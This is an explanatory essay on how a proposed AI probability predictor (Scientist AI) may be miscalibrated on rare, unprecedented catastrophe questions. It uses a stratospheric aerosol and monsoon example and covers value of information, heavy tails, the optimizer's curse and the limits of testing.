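# Why the catastrophe questions that matter most for decisions tend to be the ones a trained predictor has practised least

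## What a scientific predictor is and when its training covers a question

A scientific predictor is an AI system that takes a statement about the world and returns a probability that the statement is true. Its developers train it to fit evidence, as they would a weather model, and never reward it for bringing an outcome about. People could ask it how likely great harm is before they license a new technology, prepare for a rare disaster or attempt an intervention that nobody has tried. But these may be the questions with the fewest relevant observations and the fewest similar questions in the system's training.

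The most developed design is Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in words. A "world model" generates theories that explain the data, and an "inference machine" answers questions by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. Scientist AI remains a design, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that turns raw documents into training data but no finished algorithm. Bengio said in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that the mathematics would probably not apply to the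 first rough versions.

### From data to a probability

A query is a pair (x, y), and its answer is the probability of y given x. Both parts consist of statements that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody knows the answer yet. "Red is the best colour" has to be rewritten as a fact about a person, such as "Yoshua prefers red". Claims in the training data are rewritten in a similar way. Where a document contains a claim, the dataset records that a certain author made it at a certain time and place, and leaves its truth open. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs are entered as facts. The network then has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and the truth of the claim is one candidate explanation. This matters for catastrophes because much of the writing about them is opinion, and a decision-maker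 wants the probability of the disaster, which may be quite different from the probability people usually give it.

The number the designers are after is a Bayesian posterior. One starts from a prior, P₀, which gives every candidate theory some weight before any data come in. The prior in Scientist AI favours short theories: each extra bit that a theory needs to write it down halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. Bayes' rule then multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to the n observations in the dataset, Dₙ, and rescales. The result is the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). If exactly one of the theories is right, the answer to a query is an average over all of them:

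Pₙ(y | x) = Σ Pₙ(W | x) · P(y | x, W)

where the sum runs over the theories W. Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally well, and one puts the chance of a disaster at 40% while the other puts it at 2%. The posterior answer is 21%. Ordinary training lets a network settle on either theory, and so report 40% or 2% more or less by accident. Bengio and colleagues in 2025 counted the averaging as a safety advantage, because it keeps the system from overconfident predictions.

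Nobody can compute that average exactly for questions of any interest. In their example, the probability that the grass is wet, given rain, is easy to state. The probability that it rained, given wet grass, requires a sum over every other way the grass might have got wet, such as sprinklers, and for realistic questions the number of alternatives grows exponentially. Amortized inference avoids this sum by training a neural network, Q, on many queries in advance, with an objective that reaches its minimum only when Q matches the posterior. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and afterwards the network quickly returns an approximate answer to each new query. Answering questions can be much harder than stating the rules that determine the answers. The rules of Go fit on a page, but strong play takes a large network that has practised on a great many games generated from those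 rules.

The network cannot practise on every question. If a question can assume each of just 300 yes/no statements true, assume it false or leave it out, there are 3³⁰⁰ possible contexts, about 10¹⁴³. A predictor that accepts ordinary language faces far more than 300 statements, so nearly every query it receives will be one it never saw in training, and it has to answer by generalising from those it did see. Bengio and colleagues expect it to generalise well because sentences build their meaning out of reusable parts, and because a component they call the Explainer can propose intermediate statements to reason through. They list the expectation based on reusable parts among their assumptions, to be checked by experiment in any working system.

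### A question to carry along

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles, usually sulphate, high in the atmosphere. Nobody has done it at scale. Suppose a group of governments is considering the first large programme and wants to know whether it would sharply reduce monsoon rainfall, on which much of South Asia's farming depends.

In a query, x might be "these governments inject so many million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, at these latitudes, for ten years", and y might be "summer rainfall over India during those ten years averages at least 10% below its long-run mean". One could keep the word "sharply" instead of the 10% figure, since the design should spread its probability over the possible readings, but a number makes it clearer what would count as a wrong answer.

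Parts of the question have good precedents. Large volcanic eruptions also put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into the same kind of droplets. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of the gas in June 1991, and the planet cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius over the next year or so. Rain gauges have recorded the Indian monsoon for more than a century, and the way small droplets scatter sunlight is well understood. But Pinatubo and the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico both coincided with an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often weakens the Indian monsoon by itself, so the records from two of the best-observed eruptions cannot cleanly separate the effect of the droplets from that of El Niño.

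Other parts have no precedent. An eruption is a single pulse, and most of its sulphate falls out within a year or two. A programme would renew the particles for a decade, at chosen latitudes and seasons, while greenhouse gases went on accumulating. Nobody has observed how oceans, land and monsoon winds adjust to dimming that lasts so long, how a neighbouring state responds to a failed harvest that it blames on the programme, or what happens if the injections stop abruptly in year six. Climate models simulate much of the physical part, and the rules for Scientist AI's dataset would treat a simulation as the output of an executed computer program. The dataset would then record as fact only what the simulation produced, and it would remain a hypothesis that the atmosphere would behave the same way.

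### Where the answer can go wrong

Bengio and colleagues concede, in one sentence of the 2026 paper, that an honest predictor can still be mistaken. The data may be insufficient, the prior may be bad, or the class of models may not fit the world, and limited computing power leaves a gap between the network and the posterior. These failures behave differently, so it helps to distinguish them.

Evidence coverage is how much of the data bears on a question. Theories that make the same predictions about the first year after an eruption may differ about the tenth year of a programme. If the data don't favour any of them, they all keep some weight, and their average can land somewhere in the middle. A user who then sees 25% correctly learns that the evidence leaves the question open. But thin evidence doesn't guarantee a middling number, because the answer then depends on the prior, which can strongly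 favour shorter theories. If a short theory gives the monsoon a 1% chance of failing, and a theory ten bits longer fits the record equally well but gives it a 90% chance, the posterior answer is about 1.1%. This looks confident, but mainly because the first theory is shorter.

Query coverage is how often training included questions like the one at hand. The designers train the network, Q, to minimise its average error over a distribution of training queries, so training does little to move its answers towards the posterior on questions that are rare in that distribution. On the aerosol question, the posterior might be 25% and the network's output 4%. Nothing marks that 4% as a guess, because the network always returns a number between 0 and 1 and has no separate output for unfamiliar questions. Only the code around the network can withhold the answer.

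A question can have strong evidence but little practice in training, or the reverse. The laws of mechanics determine how far an oddly shaped bridge sags under a given load, though a network may never have practised on any bridge like it. A network could practise the question of whether Mars once harboured life in a thousand wordings, and the posterior would remain wide because the evidence is poor. For questions about a first aerosol programme, both evidence and practice are thin.

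The closest match to this distinction in the published design is "computational uncertainty", which Bengio and colleagues defined in 2025 as the part of the error that more computing, rather than more data, would remove. They propose estimating it with established statistical methods, putting a confidence interval around each output, and having the system act more cautiously where the interval is wide. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, so the system should estimate how far to trust its own answer and reject questions on which the answer is unreliable. That is sensible, but an error estimate that comes from training needs coverage too, so on an unpractised question it may fail together with the answer it is meant to check. According to the 2026 paper, the network may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training, since its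 guarantee holds for queries on average.

Developers can at least improve query coverage. Bengio and colleagues require that queries about harm receive a fixed minimum share of the training weight. They don't fix how that share is divided among the queries, however, so the aerosol question might get very little of it. Extra practice is also of limited use. If the practice cases come from the system's own world model, as the 2025 plan proposes, then a thousand invented injection programmes will teach the network what its theories imply about injection, but not whether those theories are right.

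The correct theory can also be missing altogether. The 2026 mathematics assumes that at least one correct theory lies within the class under consideration. This seems fair in principle, because theories may be of any length and may use natural language, mathematics and code, so every known scientific model should fit somewhere. In practice a finite network has to find the theories, and the 2025 paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with an altimeter and no sight, where a peak that nobody has visited or guessed at does not appear on the map. The paper suggests feeding the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed, which guards against forgetting a known mechanism but does not help with unknown ones. For example, until 1985 models of ozone loss lacked the reactions that take place on polar ice clouds, so they gave no warning of the hole over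 Antarctica. A predictor that averaged over all of those models would have missed the hole as well, and more computing would only have calculated the same wrong average more precisely.

### What depends on the answer

A guardrail blocks an action, or withholds an answer, when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In Scientist AI, the system compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by more than a set margin.

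A network that outputs 4% where the posterior is 25% would therefore let the aerosol programme pass any check set at 5%. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover this case, because it concerns networks that underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries. In the paper's example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to err in the dangerous direction on 10,000 turns of conversation. If 1% of comparable networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a government could approve a programme on the basis of one wrong answer, and an error that 1% of networks make is not rare. Bengio and colleagues expressly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and they leave open whether the posterior itself reflects the relevant hazards.

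How much this should worry anyone depends on three claims, one of which is that important questions tend to be novel. That claim needs an argument, because many deadly hazards are familiar. In its favour, nobody needs an elaborate predictor to learn that rivers flood in spring, and no society has a long record of the outcomes it fears most.

One objection is that a novel question breaks down into familiar ones. The monsoon question might become three steps: how long the sulphate stays aloft, how much more the land cools than the sea, and how rainfall responds to that difference. If the network has practised each step, it can combine the answers without having practised the whole question. That works only if the steps are still familiar under a ten-year programme and leave out nothing important, such as a neighbouring country's decision to start its own injections.

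The last claim is weaker. Even when nobody can work out the probability of harm, it may be possible to put an upper bound on it by reasoning from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. For the governments in the example, a trustworthy bound of 2% would be nearly as useful as the exact probability, but an equally trustworthy bound of 60% would help them very little.

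## Why the questions that decide things are often unfamiliar

The argument that important questions tend to be novel starts from the fact that an answer is useful for a decision only if it could change what somebody does. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental management, describes a measurement showing that the planned action is still the best one and will probably do even more good than the manager had thought. The news is welcome, but it has no value for the decision because the manager would have acted the same way without it.

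### When an answer is worth having

Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a new technology. Refusing yields 0. Approving brings a benefit of 1, but with probability p the technology causes a disaster with a harm of 1,000, so approving yields 1 − 1000p on average. The regulator should approve if p is below 0.001 and refuse if it is above.

If the regulator knows that p is 0.00001, approval yields 0.99. Further study of p is then worth nothing because it could not change the decision, even though the possible disaster is just as large.

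Now suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.00001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. The average of p is then about 0.01, so approval yields about −9 on average, and the regulator refuses by default. A perfect answer would reveal which value is right and lead to approval nine times out of ten, with a gain of 0.99 each time. The answer is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, which is nearly the whole benefit of the technology.

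The answer has to be reliable, though. If a study reports the wrong value 5% of the time, its worth falls to 0.35, because it will sometimes lead the regulator to approve a technology with a 10% chance of disaster. A study that is wrong 10% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a reassuring report there would still be a 1.2% chance that p was 0.1. That chance is too high to justify approval, so the regulator would refuse whatever the study found.

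In this framework, the value of an answer is never below zero, because the regulator can ignore it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) describes this as a well-known result for perfect information. The result can fail when people use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which they usually do because evidence is thin. New information can widen the range, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes. A regulator that judges by the worst probability in the range might then refuse a technology it would have approved before the study.

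High stakes also make a question harder to settle from experience. By a common statistical rule, after n trials without an accident, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below 3/n. The regulator would therefore need about 3,000 accident-free trials to be confident that p is under 0.001. If the loss from the disaster were a million instead of a thousand, the break-even probability would be one in a million, and the regulator would need three million trials. Manufacturers of a car part can collect that many, but a programme to cool the planet cannot, because each trial takes a decade and there is only one planet to run them on.

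This step has a gap, because the value of an answer depends on what the person asking doesn't know, and people can be ignorant of things that others wrote down long ago. A mayor deciding whether to allow an ammonia store beside a school could learn a lot from a predictor, even though chemical engineers have decades of accident reports on ammonia. The argument works best for decision-makers who have already consulted the record, such as a national regulator with an expert staff, because most of their remaining uncertainty is about questions the record doesn't settle.

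### Conditions nobody has observed

Data describe the conditions in which they were collected, and people usually develop a new technology to change those conditions. More data of the old kind may then not help. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio points out that even infinitely many observations can fit several causal models if they don't cover every intervention.

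For example, dry summers in India tend to be hot. This could be because a lack of rain heats the land, since cloud and wet soil keep it cool, or because heat somehow suppresses rain. If temperature and rainfall were the only data, both explanations would fit equally well even after a thousand years of measurements. But they lead to different predictions about what would happen if somebody shaded the country with sulphate. If heat suppresses rain, shading should bring more of it. If a lack of rain causes the heat, shading won't increase rain, and may even reduce it by making the land draw in less of the ocean's moist air. Physicists can choose between these two explanations because they understand how evaporation cools the soil, but with a less familiar mechanism there may be no other way to choose.

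Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers train them on simulated scenarios that are rare in real data. This works because programmers know roughly how children, lorries and brakes behave, so they can simulate a child running out from behind a lorry. Simulations of aerosol programmes would only reproduce the theories that are in doubt.

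The same plan appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people hold back from experiments that have an unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, and mentions geoengineering as a field where people have applied it. A government that follows the principle refuses such experiments by default. This puts it in the same position as the regulator who thinks p might be 0.1, for whom a reliable answer is worth the most.

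### What the record leaves out

A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year is absent from about 90% of hundred-year records. It would be just as rare in training if developers sampled practice scenarios in proportion to their probability, since about 999 of every 1,000 simulated years would not include it.

Prevention removes more of the evidence. In the 1990s researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of the models learnt that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The model described what happened to asthmatics under that policy fairly well, but a hospital deciding whom to send home would need to know what happens without it. Many questions about catastrophe likewise ask what would happen without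 existing precautions. When engineers, inspectors and doctors work hard to contain a hazard, its low death toll does not show how bad it would be if they stopped.

Warnings also complicate the record. Suppose a predictor announces a 30% chance of disaster and the government cancels its programme. The data then contain an alarming forecast and no disaster, but this reveals little about whether the forecast was right. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2026 that a released prediction can change the events it is about. Their design treats the release as an action whose effects the network can model, so one can ask how likely harm is with the warning and without it. This keeps the question well defined, but people still observe only one of the two outcomes.

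*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the more contentious claim that people underestimate the chance of disasters that would have left nobody to record them, because they can only ever find a history that their own species survived. Suppose 2,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and the people on each planet have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 1,000 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 100 of the other 1,000. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only 100, or one in 11, had an eruption. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

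Ćirković and colleagues thought the effect would matter for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares, where estimates of these risks rest on traces found on Earth. Lunar craters could in principle be used to check the estimates, because the Moon's record does not depend on anybody's survival. But in 2010 nobody could date a large set of lunar craters precisely, and most of the big ones come from a period of heavy impacts about four billion years ago.

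The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upwards. Planets with frequent eruptions seldom last long, so a long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias. Suppose a planet has lasted 11 periods with one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, the probability of that history is

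11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005

and if the chance is 1/11, it is

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039.

The history therefore favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 72 to 1. The 0.1, the probability of surviving the eruption, appears in both lines and so cancels. The same happens in the general formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters, where the deadliness of the events is a separate factor. The best estimate of the rate is still the number of eruptions divided by the number of periods.

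Thomas compares the survivors to a man who flips a coin to find out whether it is fair, while his dog barks at some of the heads. Once he has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. The comparison depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist and are who they are, and Thomas expects part of his treatment of that to be controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

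Thomas's argument seems stronger, and the dispute matters little for most decisions anyway, because a failed monsoon, for example, would leave plenty of people to record it. Even if Thomas is right, a short record proves little, since 11 periods without an eruption are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an eruption chance of about 24% in each period.

### Losses larger than any on record

Falls on stairs kill people one or two at a time, and the yearly total changes slowly. But a few epidemics, such as the Black Death and the influenza of 1918, killed more people than hundreds of smaller outbreaks combined. Statisticians call losses with this pattern heavy-tailed.

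A simple model of losses is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1), and events larger than u account for a share u^(1−α) of the expected harm. The largest event in a record of n events is typically around n^(1/α).

If α = 1.2, the largest of 100 recorded events will be around 46, and about 46% of the expected harm comes from events larger than that. With ten times as much data, the share would still be 32%. A predictor that matched the whole record perfectly could therefore miss a third to a half of the harm. If losses followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the share would be about 6% with 100 events and less than 1% with 1,000.

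The record also gives only an imprecise estimate of α. With 100 events, the standard error of the usual estimate is about 0.12, so an estimate of 1.2 is compatible with values from roughly 0.97 to 1.43. At 1.43 the average loss is 3.3, while at 1 or below the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses are finite, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are. The expected harm then depends on where the tail stops, and few if any of the recorded events come close to that point.

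Standard statistical tools can underestimate risk here. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) compared several ways of estimating entropic risk, a measure that gives exponentially more weight to larger losses, and found that they significantly underestimated it in a numerical example. This measure depends heavily on losses that most samples do not contain.

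Not every hazard has a heavy tail, however. An earthquake cannot release more energy than its fault allows, and a chemical plant cannot leak more than it stores. When physics or an inventory sets such a limit, people can know the worst case without having seen it.

### Choosing the option that looks safest

People rarely ask about a single option. The governments in the aerosol example might compare 20 designs that differ in latitude, season and dose, and choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an option chosen this way turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. A design can have the lowest estimate because it is safer or because its risk was underestimated, and choosing the lowest selects for both.

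In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the best-looking option then averages 0.85, all of it error. The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, correcting the 0.22 and 0.05 in their original paper.

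For risk estimates the effect can be large. Suppose all 20 aerosol designs have a 1% chance of wrecking the monsoon, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by a factor of three, as often too high as too low (the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of log 3). A single design would have about a 7% chance of passing a check that requires an estimated risk below 0.2%. The lowest of the 20 estimates would typically be around 0.13%, and it would pass about 77% of the time.

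The search also favours unfamiliar designs, because a network's errors are likely to be larger on questions it has practised less. Suppose the 20 designs are all equally dangerous. The network's estimates are off by a factor of 1.2 for the 18 that resemble past eruptions, and by a factor of five for the two that are unlike anything in training. One of those two would have the lowest estimate about two times in three. A government could therefore start with mostly familiar options and end up relying on an estimate for an unfamiliar one.

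Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 of a related problem, in which an AI system searches for good plans using an overconfident model of the world and finds "false treasures", plans that look good only in the model. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, where a system fits chance patterns in its data and then does worse on new cases.

An exact Bayesian posterior with the right prior would avoid the curse, since it already allows for the likelihood that an unusually good result is partly luck. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the designs' true risks vary around a typical value of 1% by about as much as the errors do, an estimate of 0.13% should move halfway to 1% on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.36%, and would no longer pass the check. But the size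 of the correction depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows very well for unpractised questions.

The right correction also depends on how the answer will be used, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomised experiments. Finding the best option is a separate aim from estimating accurately how good it is. The governments need the accurate estimate, because even the safest of 20 designs may be too dangerous to use.

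### High stakes on familiar ground

Many life-and-death decisions nevertheless rest on excellent records. Clot-dissolving drugs can prevent lasting disability after a stroke, but they cause serious bleeding in the brain in roughly one case in twenty. Doctors weigh the benefit against the risk using randomised trials of thousands of patients. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and have a few fatal accidents, and motor insurers set premiums from millions of claims.

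Familiar questions can also affect decisions, which counts against any simple version of the claim. A doctor in an emergency ward may not remember what the trials found, so a predictor that reports it correctly can change the treatment. Routine questions also come up often. If good answers about dosage saved one life in every 10,000 prescriptions, they would save 10,000 lives over 100 million prescriptions. Much of a predictor's value could come from questions where there is plenty of evidence and the predictor has had plenty of practice.

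Still, even well-recorded fields can meet unfamiliar conditions, and these have caused some of their worst surprises. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two of them broke up in the air in 1954, after repeated pressurisation of the cabin at high altitude had cracked the metal. The industry's long experience with slower, lower-flying aircraft had not prepared it for this. Insurers also decline to cover some unfamiliar risks. Before the attacks of September 2001, many American commercial policies included terrorism at little or no extra charge. Insurers then began to exclude it, and in 2002 the United States government agreed to share losses from future attacks.

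Asteroids are a more serious counterexample, because impacts are rare and potentially catastrophic but the physics is well understood. Ćirković and colleagues concede in a footnote that direct searches of the sky now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard. In February 2025 NASA's estimate of the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within days as telescopes narrowed down its orbit. There is no record of such an object hitting a city, but astronomers have centuries of practice at predicting orbits, so they had good evidence for answering a valuable question. They can be less confident about objects that telescopes have not found. Ćirković and colleagues allow for a faint possibility that large dark impactors exist almost unnoticed, and craters would still be useful evidence about those.

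### Novel under which description

Any question becomes unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, and familiar if it is described loosely enough. No surgeon has operated on this patient, on this Tuesday, with this team. A new government programme, described only as a large programme, is one of thousands, many of which had serious side effects. If novelty depended only on the wording, the claim that important questions tend to be novel would mean very little.

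A better test is to compare the predictions of theories that are still plausible given the data. A question is novel, in the sense that matters for evidence, if theories that agree about the recorded cases disagree about this one. The fact that an operation falls on a Tuesday does not make the question of its outcome novel, because no plausible medical theory makes the outcome depend on the day. Plausible theories of the monsoon give different answers about the tenth year of continuous injection even when they agree about the year after Pinatubo. Rewording the question does not remove that disagreement, though splitting it into familiar parts may sometimes resolve it.

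This gives a narrower claim that avoids the counterexamples. When the possible loss is large and the decision-makers have already made good use of the record, the questions whose answers could still change their decision are mostly ones where plausible theories fit the record but predict different outcomes. The claim covers the aerosol programme, but not the doctor who needs a reminder or 2024 YR4, for which a few more nights of observation were enough.

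This claim is fairly strong for evidence coverage but weaker for query coverage, because developers choose which questions a network practises. If they draw those questions from existing documents, or in proportion to how probable each situation is, the network will see few about rare disasters. Developers could devote the share of training set aside for questions about harm to high-stakes decisions, if they foresee those decisions. Governments would probably debate an aerosol programme for years before starting one, which would leave time for the network to practise. Developers would have no such warning of a technology that nobody has thought of yet, and a network's mistakes about it could stay hidden for a long time, because the outcomes that would expose them seldom occur.

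## Why errors on rare questions go unnoticed

Developers train a network to reduce its average error, and they usually judge the finished network by an average too. If one query in 10,000 is about an unprecedented catastrophe, those answers get one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, however wrong they are. A network can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong by a factor of 100 on the question a government most needs answered.

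### A hundredfold error in the average

Log loss is a common way to score probabilities. If a network gave probability q to the thing that then happened, its loss is −ln q, in units called nats. It loses 0.69 nats if it gave the actual outcome 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave it 1%. Over many questions the loss is lowest for a network that outputs the true probabilities, so any other output has an extra cost. When the true probability of harm is p and the network outputs q, the extra cost is on average

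p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In Scientist AI the posterior takes the place of p, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose p is 0.01 and the network outputs 0.0001. The extra cost of each such query is

0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats.

If these queries are one in 10,000, the network's errors on them raise its average loss by about 0.0000036 nats. A second network that answers the rare queries perfectly but outputs 50.13% whenever the true probability is 50% would have about the same average loss, if most of its queries are of that coin-flip kind. Hardly anybody would care about the second network's error, but the first network understates the chance of a disaster a hundredfold.

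Training corrects the error only slightly for the same reason. Networks usually produce a probability by passing a score through the logistic function, and the expected push on that score is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.0099. A network that outputs 49% for a fair coin gets a push of about the same size, and far more often if coin-flip questions are common.

Scoring against real outcomes can even make the wrong answer look better. In a random test of a million questions, about 100 would be of the rare kind, and if each has a true 1% probability of harm, there is a 37% chance that none of them ends in harm. In that case, a network that output 0.0001 for all of them has a lower loss than one that output the correct 0.01. Its loss is higher if even one of the 100 ends in harm.

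### Frequency and stakes

An average over queries weights each query by how often it comes up, not by how much an error on it would affect decisions. If the true chance of disaster is 0.01 and the predictor outputs 0.0001, the regulator, whose break-even probability was 0.001, would approve a technology that loses 9 on average. The coin-flip error of 0.13 percentage points adds the same amount to the average training loss but would almost never change a decision.

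Disaster managers already think in terms of consequences. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the disaster-management specialist Juliette Kayyem sorts risks by probability and potential harm, and measures success by the harm avoided, such as the difference between 100,000 deaths and 4,000. By her account, officials still spend most of their time on events that are both likely and serious, so unlikely but very serious events get only a share of the remaining time.

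Developers can give rare queries more weight, and Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share for queries about harm. If the rare queries in the example had a tenth of the total weight instead of a ten-thousandth, the same error would add 0.0036 nats to the average loss, about as much as a four-point error on coin-flip questions. Training would then have a much stronger signal to correct it. Reweighting does not distort the target, because each query's loss is lowest at the true probability whatever its weight. The weights only affect which errors remain when training stops.

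This holds as long as the weight depends on the question and not on the outcome. A developer might be tempted to count every case that ended in disaster ten times over. The loss would then be lowest at

(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09,

so the network would learn to output 9% for a 1% risk.

It is harder to know in advance which questions have high stakes. How long sulphate droplets stay in the stratosphere is a routine question for a chemist, but the stakes become high when governments plan a programme around the answer. Developers can guess that queries containing the word "disaster" matter, but the dangerous error may be in the answer to a routine query like this one.

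### What epistemic caution guarantees

Bengio and colleagues address overconfidence with a property they call epistemic caution. For a small number ρ, such as 0.005, the network fails on a query if its output is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same end. An output of 0.0001 with a posterior of 0.01 is a failure at ρ = 0.005, but not at ρ = 0.05, because the posterior is then within ρ of 0. A network is epistemically cautious if, for every choice of ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

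The proof that Scientist AI would have this property takes only a few lines because it follows almost directly from Assumption 4.13 in the 2026 paper. Under this assumption, the network converges to the posterior in probability over deployment queries. This means there is a margin of error that shrinks to zero, and the share of deployment queries on which the network differs from the posterior by more than that margin also shrinks to zero. In any failure at level ρ, the network differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2. Once the margin falls below ρ/2, every failure is therefore among the queries whose share shrinks to zero.

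With unlimited training this would be enough even for questions that come up once in 10,000, because the share of failures eventually drops below any fixed number. But training stops at some point, so Bengio and colleagues define a version in which the network fails on at most a share ε of queries. If ε is 0.001, the network can fail on every query about unprecedented catastrophes, and on nine other equally rare classes, and still be within that limit.

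The assumption also measures misses as plain differences between probabilities. In the example, the difference between 0.0001 and 0.01 is 0.0099, so while the margin is still 0.01, the hundredfold error doesn't count as a miss, however many such queries there are. The guardrail in the same paper compares log odds, and on that scale the difference is large. A network could therefore meet a respectable accuracy standard on the first scale and be badly wrong on the guardrail's scale.

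Developers also choose the training queries before they know what people will ask. If questions about untried interventions make up one in 10,000 training queries but one in 50 queries from the governments that use the system, the network needs to have learnt to answer them much better than its training required. The convergence assumption covers this case because it concerns the queries people really ask, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the assumption holds when those queries differ a lot from the training queries.

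The paper also requires any sequence of networks whose loss approaches zero to approach the posterior on every query, including rare ones, but it doesn't specify how fast. Suppose a network's average loss is within 0.001 nats of the minimum, which on coin-flip questions would mean an error of about two percentage points. A class with one ten-thousandth of the weight could account for all of that excess. Its own excess would then be 10 nats per query, whereas the error in the example adds only 0.036.

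Bengio and colleagues compare the overconfidence that may remain on rare queries to the failure of well-established theories when new experiments reach untested conditions. They suggest conservatism in safety-critical uses, such as wide enough confidence intervals. The comparison applies closely to the aerosol programme, since ten years of injection would be an untested condition.

### Why testing does not close the gap

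Developers could test the finished network on catastrophe questions directly. Suppose they collect n cases in which the network gave a very low probability of harm, and no harm followed in any of them. If the cases are independent and the true chance of harm in each is p, a clean record like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce it 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

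and because ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n. This is the rule behind the regulator's 3,000 accident-free trials. Thirty clean cases leave room for a 10% chance of harm, and 300 leave room for 1%. To support an output of 0.0001, the developers would need about 30,000.

In the example, the network rated the chance of disaster at 0.0001, so even one disaster among those cases would look suspicious. If the true chance is 1%, about 300 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A random sample would need three million questions to include 300 of the rare kind. Developers can pick out the rare ones on purpose, but only if 300 of them exist and somebody knows how they turned out. They can't do this for aerosol programmes, because nobody has run one.

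The cases must also resemble the new one. Suppose 3,000 large government programmes have gone ahead without a regional famine, but only 30 of them interfered with the weather. If an aerosol programme is dangerous because it interferes with the weather, then n is 30, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%.

Simulated trials have a similar weakness because they are seldom independent. A team might run 100 simulations on each of three climate models and see no monsoon failure in any. If the outcome depends on whether a model contains the dangerous mechanism, all 100 of its runs will give the same result. The 300 runs then count as only three trials, and the upper bound is 63%. Even that bound may be too low, because the models may share their equations for clouds.

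Engineers can estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names importance sampling and extrapolation as the usual methods. Importance sampling makes failures more common during the test and corrects for this afterwards. It can be accurate, but it causes many failures, which is dangerous if they are severe. For monsoons, it can therefore be used only in simulation.

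Extrapolation gets around the limit of the 3/n rule by using near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured how likely a language model was to produce certain harmful outputs in response to each test query. The method could then forecast whether queries above a danger threshold would turn up in deployment, even when no test query had crossed it. The researchers repeated this on 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for each of 19 substances. The method works well when every test gives a graded result and the test cases are a random sample of the later ones. A first aerosol programme has no such sample, and near misses in volcanic data may not lie on the same curve as the programme's outcomes.

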